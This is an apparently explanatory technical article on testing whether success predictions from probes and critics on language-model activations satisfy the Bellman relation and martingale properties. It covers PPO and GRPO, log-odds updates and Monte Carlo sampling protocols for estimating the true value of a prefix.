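# Testing whether token-by-token success predictions in language models behave like a value function

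## Success predictions, value functions and the models being probed

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token can raise or lower the chance that the answer will be right. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations can estimate that chance before the answer is finished. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through reward, defines such a chance exactly as a value function, whose successive outputs must fit together in a particular way. Researchers can therefore test whether the classifier's estimates behave like a value function or only tend to be higher when the answer is right.

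Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, recorded an answer in which the chance of success collapses at a single token. The problem asks for the sum of the distinct prime divisors of A, where A is the sum of the positive divisors of 500. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, correctly found that A is 1092, but then factorized it as 2·2·7·7·13, with a 7 in place of the 3, and answered 22 instead of 25. Ko and colleagues restarted the model 64 times from each position in the answer and counted how often it ended up right. Restarts from before the wrong 7 could still succeed, but most restarts from after it failed. The study used only sampling, with no classifier. If a classifier were trained on Llama's activations to predict success, its prediction should fall at the wrong 7 by roughly as much as the measured chance did.

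The prediction has to follow the chance of success, which can change at tokens that are not errors. In an answer by another model, Qwen3-4B, to a competition problem, Ko and colleagues saw the measured chance drop from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one, and neither token was the arithmetic mistake itself. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, and the chance rose to 0.80. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) had similarly reported that the tokens that change the chance most are often not mistakes but choices that leave the model with a worse approach.

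Some anecdotal evidence suggests that activations fall when a model makes a mistake. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) plots the activation of a single neuron in a Qwen-2.5 model during an answer that began well and went wrong somewhere between the 300th and the 400th token. The activation fell over the same stretch. One neuron on a chosen answer is only an illustration, and a test first needs exact definitions.

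### Prefixes, policies and values

In reinforcement learning, a system in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) applies this to text in the usual way. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus all tokens generated so far. The action is the next token, which is simply appended to the prefix, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The reward is zero at every token until the model stops. Then a checker compares the final answer with the reference and awards 1 if they match and 0 if not.

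The policy is the language model with fixed sampling settings, which gives each possible next token a probability. The value of a prefix is the expected reward if this policy writes the rest of the answer. Because the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability of ending up correct. Ko and colleagues call it success probability. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call it the potential of a partial chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) and note its resemblance to a value function.

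The value of a prefix depends on the policy that continues it, so a value such as 0.6 is incomplete without the model, the temperature and the token limit. Bachmann and colleagues gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning, and as little as 20% of it let them solve problems they could not solve before. The same text thus has a different value when the weak model continues it than when the strong model does. The token limit also matters. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that with a limit of 224 new tokens, only 60.6% of a small model's answers to grade-school maths problems counted as correct; with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct.

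Values change unevenly within answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the change over each reasoning step on a set of competition problems and found little or none at most steps. At other steps, the change can be abrupt. Bachmann and colleagues found a sharp rise in 62% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers to hard competition questions, and only 42% climbed without a marked setback. For Llama-3.1-70B, 40% of the correct answers contained a sharp drop. A good estimate of value should therefore stay level over long stretches and then jump, which is harder to get right than a smooth climb.

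### The Bellman relation and the TD error

The rule that ties the values of neighbouring prefixes together is the Bellman relation. In words, the value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes that can follow it, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · V(s + a)

Here s is the prefix, a runs over the possible next tokens, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a, and s + a is the prefix with a appended. For a finished answer, the reward, which is 1 or 0, replaces V.

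In the factorization above, suppose the model has written "1092 = 2 · 2 ·" and will continue with 3 with probability 0.7 and with 7 with probability 0.3. If it then succeeds 90% of the time after the 3 and 10% of the time after the 7, the value before the choice must be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The temporal-difference error, or TD error, measures what happens to the value at one actual token:

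δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The TD error is the reward at step t, plus the next value times a discount factor γ, minus the current value. A discount factor below 1 makes later reward count for less. With γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, the TD error is the change in value from one prefix to the next, called the increment, except at the last token, where it is the outcome minus the last value. In the example, the increment is +0.24 if the model writes the 3 and −0.56 if it writes the 7. Weighted by the tokens' probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, the two increments sum to zero. When V is the true value, the TD error equals the token's advantage in reinforcement learning, which is how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point.

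TD errors come from reinforcement-learning theory. Neuroscientists later used them to describe the signals of dopamine neurons, which respond to reward that is better or worse than expected. Xu and colleagues use the name "dopamine neurons" only as an analogy, for units in a language model whose activations predict TD errors.

### Probes and value heads

Two kinds of trained predictor can supply the numbers for V, and they differ in what training does to the language model.

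A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity, here eventual success, from the activations of a frozen language model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed. Kirin's probes are logistic regressions, a very simple kind of classifier, trained on activations averaged over a stretch of text. Xu and colleagues use a two-layer network. Because the probe is small and the language model does not change, the probe's accuracy is evidence about what information the activations already contain. It does not show that the language model uses that information. Kirin stresses this, and therefore declines to call the finding introspection.

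A value head, or critic, is a network trained alongside the policy to predict value at every token. According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, it is typically a separate model that starts as a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, with the layer that outputs token probabilities replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training can then change all of its weights, so a good critic may have learned representations that the policy lacks. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the policy's own activations than a probe's would be. This distinction is less clear in some implementations, where the policy and the critic share weights. A critic's predictions also feed back into the policy's training, whereas a probe is trained afterwards and doesn't affect the policy.

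### Training with a critic and without one

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the standard method that uses a critic. In each round of training a language model with PPO, the policy writes a batch of answers and the critic predicts a value for every prefix in them. The algorithm uses these predictions and the final rewards to estimate an advantage for each token. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable, but a clipping rule removes the incentive to go further once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%. Meanwhile, the critic trains on the squared difference between its predictions and the returns, which are the rewards that followed.

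Squared error is a sensible choice because the number that minimizes it on average is the mean of the outcomes, which for outcomes of 1 and 0 is the probability of success. In principle, then, a critic with enough data and capacity learns the value function. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that in practice, critics trained for language models often do not come close to it.

The advantage estimate usually comes from generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) developed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It sums the TD errors from the current token onwards, multiplying the weight by γλ at each step so that later errors count less. With λ = 0, the estimate is just the current TD error, which has low variance but is biased by the critic's mistakes. With λ = 1 and no discount, the sum equals the final outcome minus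 the critic's current prediction, which is noisier but doesn't depend on the critic being right.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which does not use a critic. DeepSeek removed the critic for two reasons. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's experiments), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage for every token in that answer.

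Suppose 16 of 64 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token of a correct answer gets +1.73 and each token of an incorrect one gets −0.58. If the answer with the faulty factorization were in this group, each token in the correct calculation of 1092 would get −0.58, and so would the 7 that made the answer wrong. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, notes that such coarse credit can be a problem in long chains of reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each step with a separate reward model, but GRPO below means the version with one reward per answer.

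GRPO still estimates value at one prefix, the prompt alone, by averaging the rewards of the group's sampled answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues make this point about RLOO, a closely related method that also compares each answer with others to the same prompt. GRPO makes no such estimate after the prompt. So if a probe on a GRPO-trained model detects something that behaves like a value at every token, it must have come from pretraining or from the reward for correct answers, rather than from a critic.

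### Ranking answers and tracking value

Most work on probes for correctness reports a single score, the AUROC (many papers write AUC). This is the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1. Kirin's probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 on a synthetic logic task when applied to the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer had appeared. The probability the model assigned to its own tokens, an alternative predictor that takes little compute, had an AUROC of 0.515.

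The meaning of such a score depends on which answers are compared. If they come from different questions, a predictor can do well by telling hard questions from easy ones. On 1,164 further questions, Kirin found that simple facts about the question, together with token probabilities, predicted success about as well as the activations did. Xu and colleagues score their value probe before the first token of the answer. At that point, the probe averages 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, while question length averages 0.62. For one model, question length scores higher than the probe on both benchmarks.

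Comparing answers to the same question removes question difficulty as an explanation. Kirin did this too, and the probe scored the correct answer above the incorrect one 74% of the time, though on only 73 pairs. The same test on grade-school maths problems was inconclusive. This is better evidence that the probe picks up something about the particular answer. But the comparison uses only one number per answer, so it doesn't test whether the numbers at tokens 200 and 300 of the same answer are related in the way a value function requires.

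A predictor can rank answers well without tracking their progress. In a contrived example, half of the questions are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. The predictor outputs 0.9 or 0.1 based on the question alone and repeats that number at every token. Its AUROC is 0.90, and it is perfectly calibrated, since answers with a prediction of 0.9 succeed 90% of the time and those with a prediction of 0.1 succeed 10% of the time. Yet it would stay at 0.9 when the model wrote the wrong 7. Because its prediction never changes, it also trivially satisfies the Bellman relation until the final token, where the outcome arrives and the relation fails.

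Calibration, like ranking, does not settle whether a success prediction behaves like a value function. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports a probe that predicts whether an intermediate answer will be correct before the model has fully written it, with an average calibration error as low as 0.03. This is a good result, but a predictor could achieve it even if its predictions barely changed within any one answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) goes further and concludes that models internally track their own progress, because its probes succeed within the first few tokens of reasoning and stay accurate afterwards. That does not follow, because we would expect the same steady accuracy from a prediction that forms early and then hardly changes.

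A predictor can also move at the right moments without being a value function. For instance, a predictor could output the square of each true value in the factorization example. Squaring preserves their order, so AUROC and any other score based only on ranking would not change. But the prediction before the choice would be 0.66², or about 0.44, while the weighted average of the predictions after it would be 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.57, so the Bellman relation would fail by 0.13 at a single token.

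Real critics show the same separation. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) followed a critic through training and found that it became better at telling successful answers from failed ones while its predictions varied less and less within each answer, a failure they call value flattening. Judged by AUROC alone, that critic was improving. Whether a probe reads a value therefore depends on whether its predictions change at the points within an answer where the chance of success changes, in the right direction and by the right amount.

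## What the Bellman relation predicts about a sequence of success estimates

The Bellman relation limits how success estimates can change within an answer, and a small example is enough to show how. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of answering a question correctly. It begins with step A with probability 0.6, which raises the chance to 0.7, or with step B with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 0.2. It then finishes the answer, which is right or wrong. The relation holds at the start, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. It holds over any stretch of text, so a step can be one token or fifty. The answer can go four ways:

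| First step | Answer | Probability | First increment | Last increment | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.42 | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0.13 |
| A | wrong | 0.18 | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.53 |
| B | right | 0.08 | −0.3 | +0.8 | 0.73 |
| B | wrong | 0.32 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.13 |

### Increments average zero and are uncorrelated

A later prefix contains every token of the earlier one, so moving forward only adds information. Averaging the later values over everything the policy might write in between gives the earlier value, so the increments average zero. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states this for text with a reward only at the end. In the example, the first increment averages 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0. After A, the last increment averages 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

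The average change in the prediction from one token to the next must be zero given the prefix, which is a stricter condition than a zero average over a dataset. If predictions always rose by 0.1 on geometry questions and fell by 0.1 on algebra questions, they would violate the relation at every prefix, even though the changes could average zero overall.

The average increment is also no longer zero once answers are sorted by outcome. Of the correct answers, 84% begin with A, so their first increment averages 0.84 × 0.2 − 0.16 × 0.3 = +0.12. For the wrong answers it averages −0.12. Even exact values therefore rise on average in a plot that shows only correct answers, so a probe whose estimates rise in such a plot is not necessarily biased.

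*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests a weaker consequence of the zero-mean property, that the current belief should not predict how it will change. A judge model rated the confidence that language models expressed before and after reasoning about forecasts, contested opinions and paper reviews. The earlier rating often predicted the change. This result is about confidence expressed in text, and a probe on the same models' activations could behave differently.

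Increments at different times are also uncorrelated. Once the model has written A, the first increment is fixed at +0.2 and the last one still averages zero, so their product averages zero. The same holds after B, and the argument works for any two increments in a longer answer. The increments need not be independent, though. After A the last increment is +0.3 or −0.7, and after B it is +0.8 or −0.2. Earlier increments can therefore help predict the size of later ones, but the later ones still average zero whatever came before.

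### Squared increments have a fixed expected sum

The increments in an answer add up to the outcome minus the starting value. If we square this sum and take the average, the products of different increments drop out because they are uncorrelated. What remains is the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability V₀ and 0 otherwise:

E[ Σₜ (Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ)² ] = V₀ · (1 − V₀)

Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, derive this rule for forecasts of any yes-or-no event that use a growing body of information. In the example, the squared increments average 0.06 at the first step and 0.19 at the last, which add up to 0.25, or 0.5 × 0.5. The rule holds only on average, and the totals for the four rows of the table range from 0.13 to 0.73.

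In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) give a version that applies to parts of an answer. They measure remaining uncertainty by V(1 − V) and prove that over any period, the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Here uncertainty starts at 0.25 and averages 0.19 after the first step, so it falls by 0.06, which matches that step's squared increments. Squared increments therefore show where in an answer the outcome gets settled. Augenblick and Rabin also tested the equality on thousands of people forecasting geopolitical events and found that movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by about 20%.

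The sum of squared increments can be too small because the predictor smooths its estimates. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) describes a forecaster who always moves halfway from the previous forecast to the best current one. In our example this forecaster would give 0.6 after A and 0.35 after B. The first increment still averages zero, but the last one averages +0.1 after A and −0.15 after B, so a change tends to be followed by another in the same direction. The squared increments now sum to only 0.22 on average. If a predictor instead overreacts, giving 0.8 after A and 0.05 after B, its changes tend to reverse and the average sum is 0.34.

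### Large jumps and lopsided changes

These results do not require values to change smoothly. A single jump can account for all of an answer's squared movement. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the measured value fell by 0.992 when the model wrongly wrote that "The only solution is x=0". In another answer, a correct counting step raised the value by 0.430.

The relation does limit how often large jumps can happen. From a value v, the chance of rising to u or higher is at most v/u, since otherwise the average of the next values would exceed v. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a 5% belief, which can jump to certainty at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to falls, using the chance of failure instead of success. A true fall of 0.992 must start from a value of at least 0.992, and from there it can happen at most 0.8% of the time under the policy.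 One such fall in a probe's predictions is therefore quite believable, but frequent falls from values that high would not be.

Increments can also have the same sign nearly every time and still average zero. Suppose an answer needs 20 steps, each with a 2% chance of a fatal mistake. The starting value is 0.98²⁰, or 0.668. A sound first step raises it by 0.014 and a fatal one lowers it by 0.668, so the value rises 98% of the time, yet the average change is zero. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) likewise argues that, in forecasts of whether something will happen by a certain date, a steady drift in one direction is poor evidence of irrationality when the possible changes are skewed. Counting the rises and falls in a probe's estimates therefore cannot replace computing the mean change.

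### The log-odds form

The odds of success are V/(1 − V), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A value of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.7 has log-odds of 0.85. Proposition 4.1 of Wang and colleagues' paper gives the exact effect of a token on this scale:

logit V(s + a) − logit V(s) = ln [ P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure) ]

Here P(a | s, success) is the probability that the next token is a among continuations from s that end correctly, and P(a | s, failure) is the corresponding probability among those that end incorrectly.

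The proof uses Bayes' rule. The chance of writing a and then succeeding equals both π(a | s) · V(s + a) and V(s) · P(a | s, success). The chance of writing a and then failing equals both π(a | s) · (1 − V(s + a)) and (1 − V(s)) · P(a | s, failure). When we divide the first equation by the second, π(a | s) cancels, so the odds of success after the token equal the odds before it multiplied by P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure).

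In the example, 1,000 typical continuations contain 500 successes, of which 420 begin with A, and 500 failures, of which 180 begin with A. The change in log-odds at A is therefore ln(0.84/0.36) = 0.85, which moves the value from 0.5 to 0.7. At B the change is ln(0.16/0.64) = −1.39, which moves the value from 0.5 to 0.2.

The proposition assumes a fixed policy, an outcome of 1 or 0, no discount, a value strictly between 0 and 1, and a token that occurs among both successes and failures. If the value is exactly 0 or 1, no token that the policy might write can change it, because the policy's continuations of the prefix either all fail or all succeed.

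Equally informative tokens can change the value by very different amounts, depending on the value before them. Step A multiplies the odds of success by 2.33, which raises a value of 0.5 to 0.7 but a value of 0.01 only to 0.023. So if a probe's estimates rise only slightly on questions the model is very unlikely to answer correctly, that does not show that the probe is missing the informative tokens.

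Log-odds changes add up along an answer, and Wang and colleagues built a critic on this fact. But they add up for any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, so a test has to check whether each change equals the true log ratio. Wang and colleagues point out that the identity does not guarantee this for learned outputs. Log-odds changes also do not average zero. In the example, they average 0.6 × 0.85 − 0.4 × 1.39, or about −0.05. A logistic-regression probe computes log-odds first, so a tester has to convert them to probabilities before checking whether the changes average zero.

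### How the test setup can break the pattern

These predictions assume a single policy, a single length limit and an undiscounted reward. If the tester mixes setups, even exact values can fail the test.

With a discount, the value of a prefix is the expected reward multiplied by γ once for each remaining token. At γ = 0.999, an answer that is certain to be right but has 500 tokens to go has a value of 0.61. That value climbs to 1 as the model writes, so every plain increment is positive even though the chance of success never changes. The full TD error still averages zero. Li and colleagues mention that PPO's reward at each token may also include terms such as a penalty for drifting from a reference model. A critic trained on such rewards predicts success minus expected penalties, which can be negative.

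A length limit causes problems only if it changes, because under a fixed limit the length of the prefix determines how many tokens remain. Suppose a tester restarts the model from the 2,000th and the 6,000th token of an answer and allows 8,192 new tokens each time. The later restart can produce a longer answer in total, and that alone may raise its success rate. Wang and colleagues also changed the limit, training on mathematics answers of at most 8,192 tokens but allowing 24,000 in evaluation. A predictor fitted under the first limit could underestimate how often long, unfinished answers succeed under the second.

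Sampling settings change the weights in the Bellman average. If A is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.69, because it squares the token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If the later values stayed at 0.7 and 0.2, their average would rise from 0.5 to about 0.55, and a probe trained at temperature 1 would seem to start too low. If the model always picks its most probable token, it always writes A, and the first increment is always +0.2. In practice the later values would change too, since the new settings also apply to the rest of the answer.

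The last case is text that the policy did not write, such as a human solution, another model's answer or an answer with an inserted error. The increments along such a text need not average zero, although each prefix still has a value and the Bellman relation still holds over the policy's own possible next tokens. If another writer chose A 90% of the time, the first increment would average +0.15. Song and colleagues describe a milder form of this mismatch in ordinary training, where weight updates and numerical differences between software systems make the current policy differ from the one that wrote an answer. A tester can correct for the mismatch by weighting tokens by the policy's own probabilities, or avoid it by sampling fresh answers from the policy.

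### Calibrated predictions can still fail

A probe can also fail the martingale test when the text and settings are right and it is perfectly calibrated at every position. The martingale argument relies on each prefix containing all earlier ones, but a probe usually reads the activations at a single position, which may not retain everything that earlier activations contained.

Suppose that in the example, the model follows its first step with a routine sentence that does not affect the chance of success. Right after the step, the activations distinguish A from B, and the probe correctly outputs 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. At the end of the routine sentence, the activations at that position no longer distinguish them. The best prediction from those activations alone is 0.5 for every answer, which is perfectly calibrated because half of the answers succeed. Yet the probe's output always falls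 by 0.2 after A and always rises by 0.3 after B, while the true value does not change. The squared increments sum to 0.37 on average instead of 0.25.

Wilkinson and Ferro prove in general that a sequence of forecasts ending with the outcome is a martingale exactly when each forecast is the correct probability given some body of information, and each body of information contains the one before. A sequence can therefore fail to be a martingale even if each forecast is calibrated on its own. A forecaster may ignore some of the available evidence, but must keep using any evidence that went into earlier forecasts.

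The website Fangraphs estimates a baseball team's chance of winning from how often teams won in similar past situations, a method that aims directly at calibration. Augenblick and Rabin checked its predictions for 11,753 games and found that they moved only 93% as much as they should have, given how much uncertainty fell. The deviation is small but statistically clear. Its cause can't be inferred from the deviation alone, because smoothing also lowers total movement, and lost information can raise or lower it.

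For a language model, a failure of this kind is ambiguous, because the information that separates A from B may be available to the model even if it is absent from the one position that the probe reads. Most language models are transformers, which can draw on the activations of all earlier tokens when they process a new one. A probe that also received the activations from all earlier positions would avoid this problem in principle.

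### What determines the value uniquely

Passing the tests is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The Bellman relation does determine the value completely if it holds at every prefix and the prediction for each finished answer equals its outcome. At a prefix one token short of the length limit, every possible next token finishes the answer, so the relation sets the prefix's value to the average of known outcomes. These values determine the values of prefixes one token shorter, and so on back to the prompt. Song and colleagues use a related argument in one of their proofs, that a martingale of limited length that always ends at zero must be zero throughout. The difference between a predictor that meets both conditions and the true value is such a martingale, so the predictor equals the true value.

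A test that leaves out the final outcome cannot detect a constant error. A predictor that is 0.1 too high would output 0.6 at the start of the example, 0.8 after A and 0.3 after B. The relation still holds, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the error shows only when the estimates are compared with the outcomes. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same effect with discount factors γ below 1, where a constant error of 1 violates the relation by only 1 − γ.

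They also show that if the data lack even one relevant transition, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the relation exactly on the rest. In their experiments on standard control tasks, value functions trained to minimize violations of the relation had the smallest violations but were further from the true values than functions trained by an iterative method. A language model has too many possible prefixes for a tester to check the relation at every one.

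Testers instead average over many prefixes, and such averages can hide large errors. A predictor that outputs 0.5 throughout the example until the outcome arrives is an extreme case of value flattening. It still passes all three tests, because over all answers its increments average zero and are uncorrelated, and their squares sum to 0.25. Wilkinson and Ferro's result implies that it must pass, since it is calibrated and uses no information about the answer, so it has none to lose. Its error appears only if we look at A and B separately. After A, the last increment averages +0.2.

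More data of the same kind would not help. *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge* (2019) recounts an example by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in which two processes produce identical data for a learner that cannot distinguish two of the states in one process. Yet the same predictions satisfy the Bellman relation perfectly in one process and violate it in the other. Likewise, the constant predictor's record, 0.5 followed by success or failure, would look the same if every answer really were a coin toss until its last token. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to restart the model after A and count how many continuations succeed. About 70% would succeed in the constant predictor example, compared with about 50% if every answer were a coin toss.

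## Estimating the true chance of success at a prefix

A tester can estimate the value of a prefix by having the model continue from it to a complete answer many times. The share of these answers that are correct is called the Monte Carlo value, after the general method of estimating a quantity by random sampling. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that language models suit this method well because a prefix is only text, so the tester can restart from any point in an answer, whereas most reinforcement-learning environments can restart only from the beginning.

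The tester first chooses prompts, samples answers, and picks the positions to test, called anchors. The tester then samples continuations from each anchor, grades them, and records each original answer's own outcome as its final value.

### Choosing prompts and sampling answers

Prompts of medium difficulty are the most useful. The expected sum of squared increments, V₀(1 − V₀), is 0.25 for a prompt that the model solves half the time but only 0.01 for one that it solves 99% of the time, which leaves almost no movement for a predictor to track. Prompts with little movement are common. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a model answered 128 problems eight times each and gave both right and wrong answers to only 46 of them. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept only problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time.

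The tester should screen prompts with one batch of answers and run the test on a fresh batch. Suppose the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, and the tester keeps the prompt only if eight answers include both a success and a failure. About a third of batches pass this screen, and on average about 15% of the answers in those batches are correct. If the tester reuses those answers, their average outcome exceeds the starting value of 0.05 by about 0.10, so even exact values seem to violate the Bellman relation.

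### Placing the anchors

Most studies place anchors at fixed fractions of each answer, so that answers of different lengths are compared at similar stages. Li and colleagues place them every 5% and Wang and colleagues every 10%. But nobody knows where 25% of an answer lies until the answer is finished, so an anchor's position carries information about the answer's final length.

For example, suppose an answer has an even chance of being right, and its first 20 tokens determine whether it is. Right answers end at 40 tokens and wrong ones at 400. The 25% anchor then falls at token 10 of the right answers, where the value is still 0.5, and at token 100 of the wrong ones, where it is 0. The values at this anchor average 0.25, although the prompt's value is 0.5. Fixed fractions are therefore unsuitable for testing whether increments average zero, but they are fine for comparing predicted and measured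 values at the same anchors, which is how both studies used them.

That test needs anchors placed by a rule that doesn't depend on the rest of the answer, such as every 500 tokens or at the end of each paragraph or reasoning step. Step boundaries, which Kazemnejad and colleagues used, also make each change correspond to a readable claim. Some answers will end before the later anchors under any such rule. In *Unlocking the Critic*, 14% of answers had finished by 2,048 tokens and 62% by 4,096. The tester should keep finished answers in the averages, using their outcomes as their values, because dropping them would again select answers by length.

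*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the estimated likelihood that the outcome shifts there, so low probability seems a poor guide to where to place anchors. The model gave high probability to many of the clearest turning points.

### Sampling and grading continuations

The continuations must come from the same policy as the answers, with the same settings. *ExTra* (2026) sampled its original answers at temperature 1.0 but its continuations at 0.7, with the least probable tokens excluded. Its values therefore belong to a less random policy than the one that produced the answers. This mismatch may be acceptable for finding promising prefixes, which was the paper's purpose, but it would spoil a test of the Bellman relation. *ProAct* (2026), which trains models to act in interactive environments, used a random policy for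 the continuations because a model with 4 billion parameters needed three to six seconds for each step. The resulting values measure the chance of success under random play, so they cannot serve as a reference for a probe on the model.

The length limit should cover the prefix and the continuation together. Li and colleagues instead allowed up to 8,192 new tokens after every prefix, although training limited the whole answer to 8,192 tokens.

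The tester should grade continuations with the same checker that grades the original answers. The original answer should not count as one of the continuations, because the estimate would then contain part of the outcome it helps to predict. The tester should put that outcome at the end of the sequence, as Li and colleagues do, because a constant error in the predictions shows up only when they are compared with outcomes.

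### Published protocols

The main studies divide their computation very differently:

| Study | Material | Anchors | Continuations per anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | Answers to competition problems | Every reasoning step | 256 |
| Li and colleagues | 64 answers | Every 5%, plus the outcome | 128 to 256 |
| Wang and colleagues | 512 answers per method and checkpoint | Every 10%, from 10% to 90% | 128 |
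| Chen and colleagues | About 5,000 prefixes in one of five sets | Random positions | 20 |
| *ExTra* | 600 prefixes from 22 problems | 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the steps | 16 |

Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 64 prompts at five points in training, for each of two training methods. With nine anchors per answer, this gave 46,080 anchors and about 5.9 million continuations.

Li and colleagues began with 128 continuations at each anchor and added 64 at a time until the 95% Wilson interval extended no more than 0.04 to either side of its centre, or until they reached 256 continuations. The Wilson interval is a confidence interval for proportions that works well near 0 and 1. Only measured values below about 0.12 or above about 0.88 can meet the 0.04 target within 256 continuations. A measured value of 0.5 would need about 600, and at 256 its interval still extends 0.06 to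 either side.

Chen and colleagues built a reusable set of prefixes with measured values, the State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB). It covers mathematics with many intermediate numbers, general mathematics, science, general questions and Python programming. In each domain, a fixed model answers the selected problems, and the benchmark randomly samples several prefixes from each answer. The reference value of a prefix is the success rate of 20 continuations from it. An estimation method's score is its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the reference values.

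With only 20 continuations, the reference values are noisy. At a true value of 0.5, the reference is off by 0.09 on average, so even a perfect predictor would have an error of 0.09 on such prefixes. This is large compared with the differences between methods. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the number-heavy problems, the average reward of 40 answers to the same problem, which ignores the prefix, has an error of 0.175, while an estimate from three continuations has an error of 0.111. For another model on programming problems, two continuations had a slightly larger error than one (0.058 against 0.052), probably by chance. SVEB also scores each value separately, so it does not test whether an estimate moves in the right direction within an answer.

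### How many continuations a jump needs

Each continuation is independently right with probability V, the true value at the prefix. A Monte Carlo value estimated from n continuations therefore has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of √(V(1 − V)/n). For a value of 0.5 and 128 continuations, this is 0.0442. A change between two such anchors includes the errors of both estimates, so its standard error is √(0.0442² + 0.0442²), or 0.0625.

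A measured jump of 0.3 is then nearly five standard errors, which noise almost never produces in a single comparison. A jump of 0.1 is only 1.6 standard errors, and noise produces a change at least that large about 11% of the time.

To see how many continuations a jump of 0.1 needs, suppose the tester accepts a change as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true value did not change, this happens 5% of the time. A measured change of exactly 0.1 reaches the line with 192 continuations at each anchor. But measured changes scatter around the true change, so the tester would still miss half of all true jumps of 0.1. To catch 80% of them, the true jump d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the line:

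d = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(2 · 0.25 / n), which gives n = 3.92 / d²

Detecting a jump of 0.1 therefore requires 392 continuations at each anchor. A jump of 0.3 requires 44, and a jump of 0.05 requires nearly 1,600. The formula assumes values near 0.5, where the noise is greatest. Detecting a jump from 0.05 to 0.15 requires only about 140 continuations at each anchor.

These numbers apply to judging one particular jump. Averages need far fewer continuations per anchor because the errors largely cancel. With 16 continuations at each anchor and success probabilities near 0.5, a single change has a standard error of 0.18, but the average of 1,000 separate changes has a standard error of less than 0.006. A tester interested in averages should usually sample more prompts and answers rather than more continuations from each prefix.

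### Filtering by signal-to-noise ratio

Wang and colleagues measure how often critics predict the direction of a change correctly (the sign accuracy), which makes little sense where the measured direction is itself mostly noise. They therefore divide each measured change by its estimated standard error:

SNR = |V₂ − V₁| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the Monte Carlo values at neighbouring anchors, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the graded outcomes, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of continuations. They report sign accuracy once for all intervals with a ratio above 0 and once for those with a ratio above 1. The filter uses only the continuations, so a critic's predictions cannot affect which intervals remain.

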